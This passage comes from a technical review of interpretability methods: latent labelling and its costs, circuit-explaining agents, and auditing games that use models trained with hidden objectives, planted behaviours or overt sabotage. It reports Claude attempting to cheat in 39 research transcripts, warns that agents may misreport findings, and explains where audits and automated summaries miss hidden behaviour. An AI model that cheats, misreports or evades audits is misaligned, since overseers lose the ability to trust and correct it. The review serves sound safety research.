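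OpenAI found that neuron labels scored better with stronger explainers but worse with larger targets. A year later, Choi and colleagues got much higher scores on a target with about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, and in many layers the most common score was around 0.5 or above. This is encouraging, but they also changed the simulator, the explainer and the example texts. In the SAGE results, GPT-5's ordinary labels worked better for the 20-billion-parameter target than for the one with 4 billion, but the dictionaries were of different kinds. Neither comparison is strong evidence about the effect of target size.

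More seriously, the explainers in the recent studies were far more capable than their targets. GPT-5 is a much stronger model than Gemma 2 2B, and so is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DAFI used. A laboratory interpreting its newest model lacks this advantage, because the best explainer available may be the target itself. Templeton and colleagues were already in this position when they used Claude 3 Sonnet to describe its own latents.

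Paulo and colleagues argue that describing which inputs activate a latent may be hard when the target model is very capable, because the explainer has to approximate the computation that leads up to the latent. If a latent responds to a subtle flaw in a mathematical proof, for example, an explainer that can't detect the flaw will find no pattern in the passages that activate the latent. The latent's effect on the output may be much easier to describe, since it might just make the model more likely to write "however".

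### Why some labels stay poor

A label can fail because the explainer missed a pattern in its examples, because the examples didn't show the pattern, or because the latent has no short description. Changing one thing at a time helps to distinguish these causes. If a stronger explainer writes a better label from the same examples, the first explainer wasn't capable enough. If the same explainer does better with more examples or its own experiments, it had too little information. If neither change helps, the latent may have no short description.

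Humans still do better than models at simulation, which suggests that ability matters somewhat. But lack of information seems to limit models more at present. GPT-5 nearly doubled its generative accuracy by running experiments, a much larger gain than the 0.06 from Llama 8B to 70B, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

Label quality also depends on how many passages the explainer sees and how they are chosen. Going from 10 to 40 passages raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and going to 60 brought no further gain. For one latent, the passages that activated it most strongly led to a label about buffers as things that separate or protect, which scored 0.80. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths showed that the latent also responded to "buff" and "Buffy", and the new label scored 0.95. For another latent, the strongest passages were clearly about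 food and leftovers, but the explainer wrote a less accurate label from the wider sample, and the score fell from 0.89 to 0.57.

Larger dictionaries make good examples harder to find. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. In the version with 16,000 latents, only about 10% were active fewer than 200 times. The passages they showed the explainer were 32 tokens long, too short to show what activates a latent that depends on text several paragraphs earlier.

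Other latents don't fit any short label. Han and colleagues describe one in Qwen3 4B that responds to "amnesty", "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not to "Amsterdam" or "hamster". A better explainer can list the cases and exceptions, but the list takes longer to read and still doesn't amount to a concept. OpenAI also suggested that some neurons may represent concepts people have no words for.

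Some of these latents are easier to explain by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one that had no simple pattern in its inputs but made the model write words about reputation. In the DAFI study, 215 latents had reliable labels for both what activates them and what they promote, and the two meanings differed for 71% of them. For example, one latent responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. Anyone tracing how a model reached an answer needs both labels, which adds to the labelling work.

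### High scores for labels that are too broad

The "stop" label has perfect recall because the neuron activates only on text that fits the label, but its precision is low because the neuron stays inactive for most uses of "stop". Overly broad labels are a real problem at OpenAI's scale. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with being the first to notice that the explanations were too broad.

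Scoring can easily miss the error. If the test text includes "the bus stop was empty", the simulator wrongly predicts an 8 on "stop", and the score in the earlier invented example falls from 1 to 0.65. But the test text usually contains only passages that strongly activate the neuron and a few random ones. If other uses of "stop" occur once in 10,000 tokens, five random excerpts of 64 tokens each have only a 3% chance in total of including one.

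The problem gets worse as latents become more specific. Suppose that a latent is active in a share *p* of passages, and that a reader using its label correctly flags a share *r* of those but also wrongly flags a share *f* of all the others. Then

precision = r p / (r p + f (1 − p))

If *r* is 90% and *f* is 1%, the reader gets 94.5% of passages right in a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages. In ordinary text, the result depends heavily on how rare the latent is.

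| Latent is active in | Score on the balanced test | Precision in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 passage in 100 | 94.5% | 48% |
| 1 passage in 1,000 | 94.5% | 8% |
| 1 passage in 100,000 | 94.5% | 0.09% |

(All values are calculations from the invented rates.)

Feature splitting adds to this problem. The label "San Francisco" would fit all eleven San Francisco latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary. Random passages rarely mention the city, so the label would pass the test for each latent, but an analyst couldn't use it to tell them apart. Paulo and colleagues found that scores were higher for the 131,000-latent Gemma dictionary than for the smaller one (0.76 compared with 0.73 on fuzzing). Part of that gain may come from easier negative examples, since random text is less likely to resemble what a very specific latent responds to.

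A better test uses negative examples that closely resemble the positive ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues rank this above tests on ordinary unseen examples, and want a label to distinguish its latent from similar ones. They also cite experiments in which some average scores were similar for trained models and models with random weights, so a good average doesn't guarantee that the labels describe something the model has learned.

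### What checking precision costs

The dictionary itself is the easiest source of difficult negatives. As Paulo and colleagues suggest, a team can replace random passages with ones that activate a latent's nearest neighbours, so the scorer reads no more text than before. Finding the neighbours takes little computing. Comparing all pairs among 12 million latents, at an assumed width of 10,000, takes about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, or under two hours on one H100 chip at half its theoretical speed. However, neighbours supply only the near misses that the dictionary has separate latents for, so some exceptions will turn up only in experiments.

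Experiments use far more text than fuzzing, which used roughly 20,000 tokens per latent. DAFI used about 758,000 and SAGE about 796,000. The following table applies the published costs to the 12 million live latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary.

| Task | Cost for 12 million latents |
|---|---|
| Write one label each (Llama 70B) | $2,400 |
| Score by detection | $71,000 |
| Score by fuzzing | $81,000 |
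| Write and select labels with Transluce's trained models | $280,000 |
| Score by simulation | $430,000 |
| Write and test labels through experiments (DAFI) | $3.1 million |
| Have people write the labels | $36 million |

(These are calculations. The DAFI figure assumes 34 cents per million tokens, the rate implied by the fuzzing price, and the last row assumes 3.6 minutes per label at $50 an hour.)

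The cost in the first row is probably too low. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels costs $200 per million latents, but at 34 cents per million tokens, the 40 passages for each latent would alone bring the cost to more than twice that. Even so, writing a label costs far less than checking it. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Llama 70B as the scorer would make fuzzing cost about nine times as much, although the two gave similar distributions of fuzzing scores.

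A check that uses only a few tests can miss errors that affect a small share of texts. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that tests each label on 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 matched texts that should not. If a label is wrong for 5% of the texts it covers, 12 random tests will miss the error 54% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects 1% of the texts, the system would need about 300 random tests. Well-chosen tests can find errors more often than random ones, but only if the explainer correctly guesses where the label is wrong.

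Experiments like DAFI's would cost about $260 million at the same rate for a dictionary with a billion live latents. They would cost about $14 for the 55 latents and other nodes in a typical pruned attribution graph, so a team can afford to check the labels behind an answer it intends to rely on. Most of the dictionary would still have cheap labels that haven't been checked this way, and anyone who searches it by label for a dangerous concept may miss a latent whose label is wrong.

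## Can AI agents carry out a whole investigation?

AI agents can perform every step of an investigation, but they aren't reliable enough to work without a person. On one 2026 benchmark of models with planted behaviours, the best-equipped agent identified the behaviour in 58% of attempts, with ten guesses per attempt. Because agents write explanations quickly and cheaply, much of the remaining human work is checking which ones are true.

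An agent here is a language model that can run code or other tools, look at the results and choose its next step. The experimental labelling systems in the previous section already worked this way on single latents. A whole investigation also involves choosing what to examine, proposing how several parts of the target model work together, testing the proposal by altering the model, and reporting the result.

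### One investigation, step by step

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE and tested it on small transformers whose workings they knew. One of these models reads a sequence of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For c, x, a it returns 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The agent receives some inputs and outputs and the components that compute the output, which include one MLP and one attention head, but no description of the task. It investigates the MLP as follows.

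1. **Observe.** The agent writes code to record the MLP's output and finds that its size differs between "x" and other letters.
2. **Hypothesize.** It proposes that the MLP detects whether the current letter is an "x".
3. **Test.** It exchanges the MLP's outputs between "x" and other letters. If the hypothesis is right, giving the "c" an "x" signal should change the answers to 1, 1 and 2/3 (by calculation).
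4. **Report.** If the result supports the hypothesis, the agent goes on to the next part. Otherwise it tries another hypothesis, up to three in all. At the end it describes each part and the task as a whole.

Rott Shaham and colleagues presented MAIA, an early agent of this kind, in 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) credits MAIA with showing that an agent can design its own experiments and use the results to refine its hypotheses.

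Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on 84 such circuits, with about two parts each, using four different language models.

| Model running the agent | Roles of parts correct | Tasks correct | Code that ran without error | Quality of test plans (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

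(People rated the test plans, for 17 parts only.)

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that always chose the most common of the five possible roles would be right 44% of the time (by calculation). The three stronger models almost always proposed hypotheses that followed from their observations, and most of their failures came in testing. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code for weaker tests.

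An agent can also get the right answer without testing it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. Claude Code identified the task in 77% of cases, as often as HyVE did with the same language model, but it altered the model under study to test its explanation in only 15 of the 31. In 12 cases it relied on observation alone, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model.

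The team also tried HyVE on a real model, Llama 3 8B, using ten parts that earlier research had linked to adding three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight correctly and two partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had identified the most tasks in the artificial circuits, got one right and seven wrong. It often mistook activity that correlated with the answer for a cause of the answer. The test covered only one circuit, but it suggests that high scores on small artificial models may not carry over to real ones.

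### Grouping and explaining attribution graphs

People who read attribution graphs spend much of their time sorting latents into supernodes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* estimates that this takes one to two researcher-hours per graph by hand, and uses GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to do it instead. The program describes each latent from its example texts, then prompts the model first to group the descriptions and then to merge or remove groups. Annotating a graph of 40 to 80 latents costs about 5 cents, and annotating one of about 585 latents costs about 60 cents.

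The automatic groups were about as coherent as the ones people made. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick which one of ten latents belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time with human groups and 81% with automatic groups of similar size. On a second test, which used text examples, both kinds of group scored about 82%. These scores show that the groups are coherent, but not that they explain the answer.

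A better test used 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The program found a group for the intermediate place, such as Texas, in 97 of them. Of the other three graphs, two contained relevant latents that the program missed, and one contained none. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely, and strengthening it made the answer more likely. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about. The program ignores each latent's layer and position and the links between latents, so it has no direct evidence of how one step leads to the next.

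At these prices, annotating the 1,000 graphs in the open-ended search described earlier cost roughly $50, while doing it by hand would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours (by calculation). One of the two graphs the researchers found interesting came from a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North". Latents for rivers were active although the sentence never mentions water, and the model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers read this as a sign of planning, but showing that the river latents influence the continuation would require intervening on them.

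In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) describe a program that runs related prompts through the target model and groups latents by how they respond, using fixed rules that a person can inspect. They test the groups mainly through interventions. The program suppresses latents for one state and its capital, strengthens those for Texas, Dallas and Austin, and checks whether the model now answers "Austin".

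This worked for 40 of 49 states with automatic groups and for 38 with groups that people made for the Texas example. It worked for no states with random latents from the same layers, and for six when the program chose the most influential latents regardless of meaning. Results varied widely by subject. The answer changed as intended in 73% of swaps between American states, 78% between fictional characters and their authors, 42% between products and founders, and 19% between paintings and painters.

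Even a successful swap may not confirm the whole explanation. The program tries different combinations of the city, state and capital groups and counts the swap as a success if any combination works. Strengthening latents that directly promote "Austin" could change the answer without showing that the model normally uses Texas as an intermediate step.

*ADAG* groups neurons by what influences them and what they influence, then uses Claude Opus 4.6 to summarize the groups. It also applies this method to prompts that lead Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful medical advice, which is closer to what a safety team would investigate.

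Automatic reading could also help with a basic limitation of these graphs. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds in general. To find the general method, someone has to compare graphs for many prompts. By the time of the review, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the public site Neuronpedia. Annotating them all by hand would take 7,000 to 14,000 hours (by calculation).

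### The auditing game

In the experiments so far, researchers told the agent which task or prompt to explain. In an alignment audit, the auditor has to find out whether a model has any hidden or harmful tendencies, without knowing what they might be. To measure how well people do this, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One group trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored it and to conceal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, tried to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

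Their tools included two ways of getting around a model's training to conceal its objective. One had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the other had it continue plain text without the format of a conversation. In these settings, a model may reveal things it has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that played the same game with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. Under realistic conditions, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

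That increase is smaller than independent attempts would produce. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time. The parallel agents must therefore have made similar mistakes, or the system lost some correct findings when it combined them. The human rate of three in four is higher, but four teams are too few for a precise comparison. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on unfamiliar models.

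Anthropic's researchers found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. In one example, internal evidence led the agent to suspect that the target model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by talking to the model. Another agent, built to hold hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but people had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

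#### A larger test with less encouraging results for dictionaries

AuditBench uses 56 models instead of one, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or cheating on programming tests, and trained each into four models by different methods. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. In each attempt, it wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then gave ten guesses.

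| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Many automatically prompted user messages | 53.2% |
| Many automatically written openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Changes to the activations meant to make the target honest | 22.3% |

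SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model, though they did help with some behaviours. The agent succeeded in only one of 16 attempts with chat alone on models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. With an SAE, it saw latents for AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and succeeded in eight. But it succeeded in 15 with automatically written texts, which require no access to the activations.

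The SAE sometimes provided a useful clue that the agent failed to follow up. On models that cheat on programming tests, the SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking whether the target model wrote its solutions around the test cases. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest it may narrow as agents become more capable.

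These results seem to contradict Anthropic's earlier finding that interpretability tools were key. The way the researchers trained the target models may partly explain this. Half of the AuditBench models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, a method inspired by the earlier game, and half learned from example conversations. With the weaker training against confession, tools that use the activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models trained on documents and made almost no difference on the others. With the stronger training, these tools lowered the success rate on both types of model.

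The benchmark also favours chat in one respect, because every planted behaviour appears in the target's outputs when the right subject comes up. Interpretability should help more when a model hides its behaviour well. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which ordinary access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### Research with a ready-made score

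Agents have done better on problems where they can measure their own progress. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* summarizes an August 2026 study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues in which Claude tried to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model, measured the result and tried again.

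Claude found methods that closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. On deception, its methods closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced safety researchers. Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results. In one run, Claude made more than 150 attempts.

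The study's benchmarks measured mitigation by scoring how the trained models behaved, so a method could succeed without anyone understanding why the failure occurred. An agent that explains a model has no comparable score to work towards, because the correct explanation is known only in specially built test cases.

Agents need supervision even when they have a ready-made score to work toward. Another Claude model reviewed about 1,600 transcripts from the study and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them.

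### What people still have to do

People still decide what the agent should look for. They supplied the circuit in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, and in audits they decide which tendencies count as harmful. These choices affect what the agent finds. Petri started from 106 written instructions, largely about opportunities for serious sabotage. An auditor using Petri's summaries got better at finding a model that agreed with users' mistakes, but worse at finding one that withheld information to protect animals.

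People also have to build test cases with known answers. Published research is the easiest source, but Haklay and colleagues found two problems when they tested an agent on six published circuit studies. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could list the components of one well-known circuit and their roles from memory. The published answers were also sometimes doubtful. One study described an attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a sample of 150 texts that token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

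Comparing final answers also hid differences in how they were reached. The agent made an average of 14 tool calls per component and tested its ideas on new prompts, but a single request to the same language model, with a fixed set of results attached, matched the published explanations about equally well.

### Why checking can become the bottleneck

An agent can produce explanations much faster than people can check them. In a real audit nobody has an answer key, so someone has to investigate every serious guess, including those from attempts that failed. The human time per real behaviour found is

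guesses per attempt × hours per check / share of attempts that succeed

If each check takes half an hour (an invented figure), checking ten guesses takes five hours. At that rate, an analyst would spend about 8.6 hours checking for each behaviour found with the best tool in AuditBench, and about 14 hours with chat alone. A more accurate agent reduces this time, but a faster one with the same accuracy only produces more guesses to check.

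Using another agent to summarize the evidence can save time but leave out important evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this on five versions of Claude, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work without concealing it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, scored them and wrote a report on each model. Its reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours.

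The automated auditor almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but its overall reports left these cases out, and the averages hid them among many milder problems, much as an average reconstruction error can hide a rare feature. Reading all 2,100 transcripts at three minutes each would take 105 hours, so the researcher had to use the automatic scores to choose which ones to read. This worked for saboteurs that made no effort to hide, but Treutlein and colleagues did not test models that conceal their sabotage or recognize an audit.

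### Checks that don't depend on trusting the agent

The most direct way to check an agent's explanation is to predict what an intervention will do and then run the intervention. In the letter-counting example, the explanation predicts answers of 1, 1 and 2/3, and anyone with the model can test this without relying on the agent's reasoning. The prediction has to be specific enough to be proved wrong, and random changes of the same size should not produce the same effect. Birardi and Paulo used random latents for this comparison.

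Haklay and colleagues propose a similar check for claims that several attention heads do the same job. If two heads really are interchangeable, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The size of the change gives a distance between each pair of heads, and the check then calculates for each head

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where *a* is its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the group is distinct, and a negative score means that the head is closer to another group. Over five tasks, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07, and the experts' groups between 0.02 and 0.21. Scores this low for the experts suggest that their groups were loose or that exchanging weights is a crude measure of function. The check also says nothing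 about the description, since a well-formed group can have a wrong label.

An intervention tests only the part of an explanation that predicts its result, and only on the prompts tested. In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, the agent claimed that an MLP detected spam by combining information from earlier words. It planned to replace the MLP's activity on spam words and look for a drop in performance. A drop would show that the MLP matters, but not that it combines information from earlier words. A person still has to notice gaps like this. An agent may also misreport what it did or found, so whoever checks its work needs the code and the raw results.

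Researchers can test an auditing agent on planted behaviours because they know what it should find. But the success rate depends heavily on how they planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools in AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which type a future model with an unintended flaw would resemble. A behaviour trained in deliberately may also leave clearer traces than one that develops by itself. Researchers can plant only the kinds of behaviour they have thought of, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how often the agent misses other kinds.

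## Is a complete dictionary needed, or will cheaper partial methods do?

Partial methods are usually enough when researchers already know what they are looking for. In these cases, simple classifiers have mostly matched or beaten SAEs while using a tiny fraction of the computing. Ruling out dangers that nobody has thought of would require a nearly complete account of the model. No method provides one, and researchers disagree about whether to keep working towards it.

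### The dispute

Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's study of SAE scaling, argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay from 2025. He says it matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as when a model may or may not be scheming. He also expects future AI to differ a lot from today's, and argues that developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. Barez and colleagues also warn that "safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly".

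Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also once hoped for full understanding. According to the interviewer Wiblin, he now thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead. A forum thread about the interview, *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, quotes him: "This idea that we could fully understand the model hasn't really panned out." His team argues in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that partial understanding is enough for much useful safety work.

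A reply to Gao's essay goes further and argues that full understanding is unattainable. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require knowing all of the model's detail, it argues, because hidden structure anywhere in it could invalidate the answer. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* adds that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp.

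This argument is a problem for both sides, because if certainty about one question requires understanding everything, targeted methods can't provide it either. Another commenter points out that when developers use an interpretability signal to select or train models, they favor models whose thoughts the signal doesn't detect. Full understanding might be less vulnerable to this. So the practical question is how much confidence each approach can provide for the computing and analyst time it takes. The evidence is much better for questions that people can state in advance.

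### What a linear probe costs

A linear probe is a classifier that looks for one property in a model's activations. Researchers collect examples with and without the property, record an activation vector *x* for each, and fit a direction *w* and an offset *b*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the property is present. In an invented example with two dimensions, *w* is (5, −2) and *b* is −1. The activation (0.9, 0.2) gives 4.5 − 0.4 − 1 = 3.1, so *p* is about 96%. The classifiers that detected the 2024 trigger in the experiment described at the start work this way.

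The table compares a probe on the middle of Gemma 2 9B with an SAE at the same place. The number of examples comes from the DeepMind experiment described below.

| | Linear probe | SAE with 131,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 3,585 | 940 million |
| Text needed | 4,046 labelled prompts | 8 billion tokens, unlabelled |
| Time on one H100 chip | 7 seconds | 66 hours |
| Extra computing per token in use | 0.00004% | 5% |

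(The parameters, times and percentages are calculations. They assume 100 tokens per prompt and a chip running at half its theoretical speed, and they include running the target model up to its middle layer.)

Labels can be expensive. If a person spent half a minute on each of the 4,046 prompts, the work would take 34 hours and cost about $1,700 at $50 an hour, compared with about $200 to rent the chip for the SAE. Teams often avoid this expense by taking positive and negative examples from different existing datasets, but a probe may then learn an irrelevant difference between them. Each new question also needs its own examples, while a dictionary covers many concepts at once.

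### SAEs against probes

If an SAE's latents match the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few latents should be less likely than an ordinary probe to pick up irrelevant patterns, and so should work better on unfamiliar text. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this prediction on a practical task, detecting users who ask a chat model for something harmful.

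They trained the classifiers on harmful and harmless prompts, some of which they had altered to make the task harder. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, text designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but only asked the model to count the words in it. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and alterations.

The measure was AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar test. A single latent could not fit the training examples. About 20 latents together fit them and also worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar test. Continuing to train the SAEs on conversations closed about half the gap.

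The SAE also seems to lose relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. They suggest two other explanations: "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may represent irrelevant patterns just as well as relevant ones. They could not tell which explanation was right.

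#### A test on 113 datasets

A single task might happen to suit probes, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covers 113 yes-or-no tasks on Gemma 2 9B, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page or whether a place is in Manhattan. It repeats the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

For each task, they fitted a classifier to the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared this with five standard methods applied to the activations, ranging from a linear probe to a small neural network. They then imitated a practitioner who tries every method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. If SAEs are useful, adding them to the options should raise the test score.

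With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions in which they expected SAEs to help:

- With as few as two training examples, or with up to 95% of them in one class, adding SAEs brought no meaningful improvement.
- With up to half of the training labels flipped at random, an SAE classifier did no better than a linear probe.
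- On eight tasks with altered test data, such as translated text, linear probes generally did better.

One latent shows why translation caused trouble. It identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on the French translation because it did not activate on the French phrase at all.

Earlier work at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAEs when using each latent's highest activation anywhere in a passage, not just on the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of the datasets. When SAE classifiers and the alternatives both used only the last token, the SAE classifiers won on only 2.2% of datasets. Letting the SAE classifiers use the whole passage raised this to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when ordinary probes could also use the whole passage, by learning one direction to weight each token and another to score it.

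*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising SAE results "initially tricked" the researchers several times, until they found a stronger alternative. Newer SAE designs did slightly better on the probing tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The pattern is similar for controlling a model. In a benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Adding a direction calculated directly from the activations scored 84.5, while the corresponding SAE method scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

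These studies are strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a property for which labelled examples exist. They provide less evidence about using SAEs to trace how a model reaches an answer. A probe can't do this, because it can show that information is present in the activations but not that the model uses it.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

The best argument for dictionaries is that a team examining an SAE's latents may find something to investigate that nobody expected. To train a probe for deception, by contrast, the team must first think of deception and collect examples of it.

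In the DeepMind experiment, for example, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The team checked the data and found that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training their final classifiers. Smith and colleagues say they might never have noticed the problem using linear probes alone. The SAE therefore contributed to the near-perfect probe's success.

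Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responds to ungrammatical sentences, and its activations often conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the original labels. On the mislabelled sentences, this single latent was considerably more accurate than a linear probe trained on the faulty labels.

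But an ordinary probe could have revealed both kinds of problem. Kantamneni and colleagues found many of the same grammar errors by looking at where a linear probe disagreed with the labels. In a dataset of human and AI writing, an SAE latent led them to notice that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. They later got the same clue from a linear probe, which responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. The SAE was more convenient because its latents already had descriptions and examples to browse.

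The better evidence that SAEs aid discovery comes from findings about the models themselves. Google DeepMind credits SAEs with helping to show that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, that they plan ahead, and that one specially trained model had a hidden goal. However, SAEs gave an agent little benefit in the larger auditing benchmark described in the previous section.

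All of these discoveries came from incomplete dictionaries. They are a reason to have a dictionary to search, but they don't show that it must be complete, or that a model is safe if the search finds nothing.

### DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing fundamental SAE research after these results. The team later wrote that it had spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction and sparsity and had learned little about whether SAEs were useful. The team now starts from a practical problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

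Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests but had also become much better at recognising that it was being tested. The researchers found a direction for this recognition by comparing the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this method, which needed only those two prompts. The method worked because the researchers already suspected that the model recognised tests.

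One objection to this approach is that people can rarely predict how a major discovery will be used. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a reader asks how Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance what their theories would be good for. DeepMind's team still considers ambitious work one bet among several, but wants researchers to judge it by its results on practical tasks.

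In December 2025, Google DeepMind nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2, the collection of dictionaries discussed earlier. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team no longer prioritizes this research, but that it hopes others will find the collection useful. The release is consistent with that change in priorities because other researchers can now use the dictionaries without having to train them. The team warns, however, that tracing with the wider dictionaries can take a lot of computing on large models, and suggests using the 16,000-latent versions instead.

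### Asking questions about activations in words

Instead of building a dictionary, researchers can train a language model to answer questions about activations directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target model. They give it a question containing placeholder tokens and add activations from the target at those positions:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

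*h* is the copy's own activation at a placeholder, and *v* is the activation being asked about. The formula rescales *v* to the same length as *h*. The question can be anything, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

The training set has about 1 million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answers questions about instructions that the target received. In the second, it classifies a text from the target's activations. In the third, it predicts the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. This third task needs no human labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like.

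Training took 10 hours on one H100 chip for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours on a newer H200 for a 70-billion-parameter one. At an assumed $3 an hour, those runs would cost $30 and $270. Anthropic estimated that a cross-layer transcoder on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model would take about 3,844 H100 hours.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets, and compared them with earlier methods.

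| Task | Activation oracle | Best earlier method using activations |
|---|---|---|
| Name a secret word that the target only hints at | 21% | 4% |
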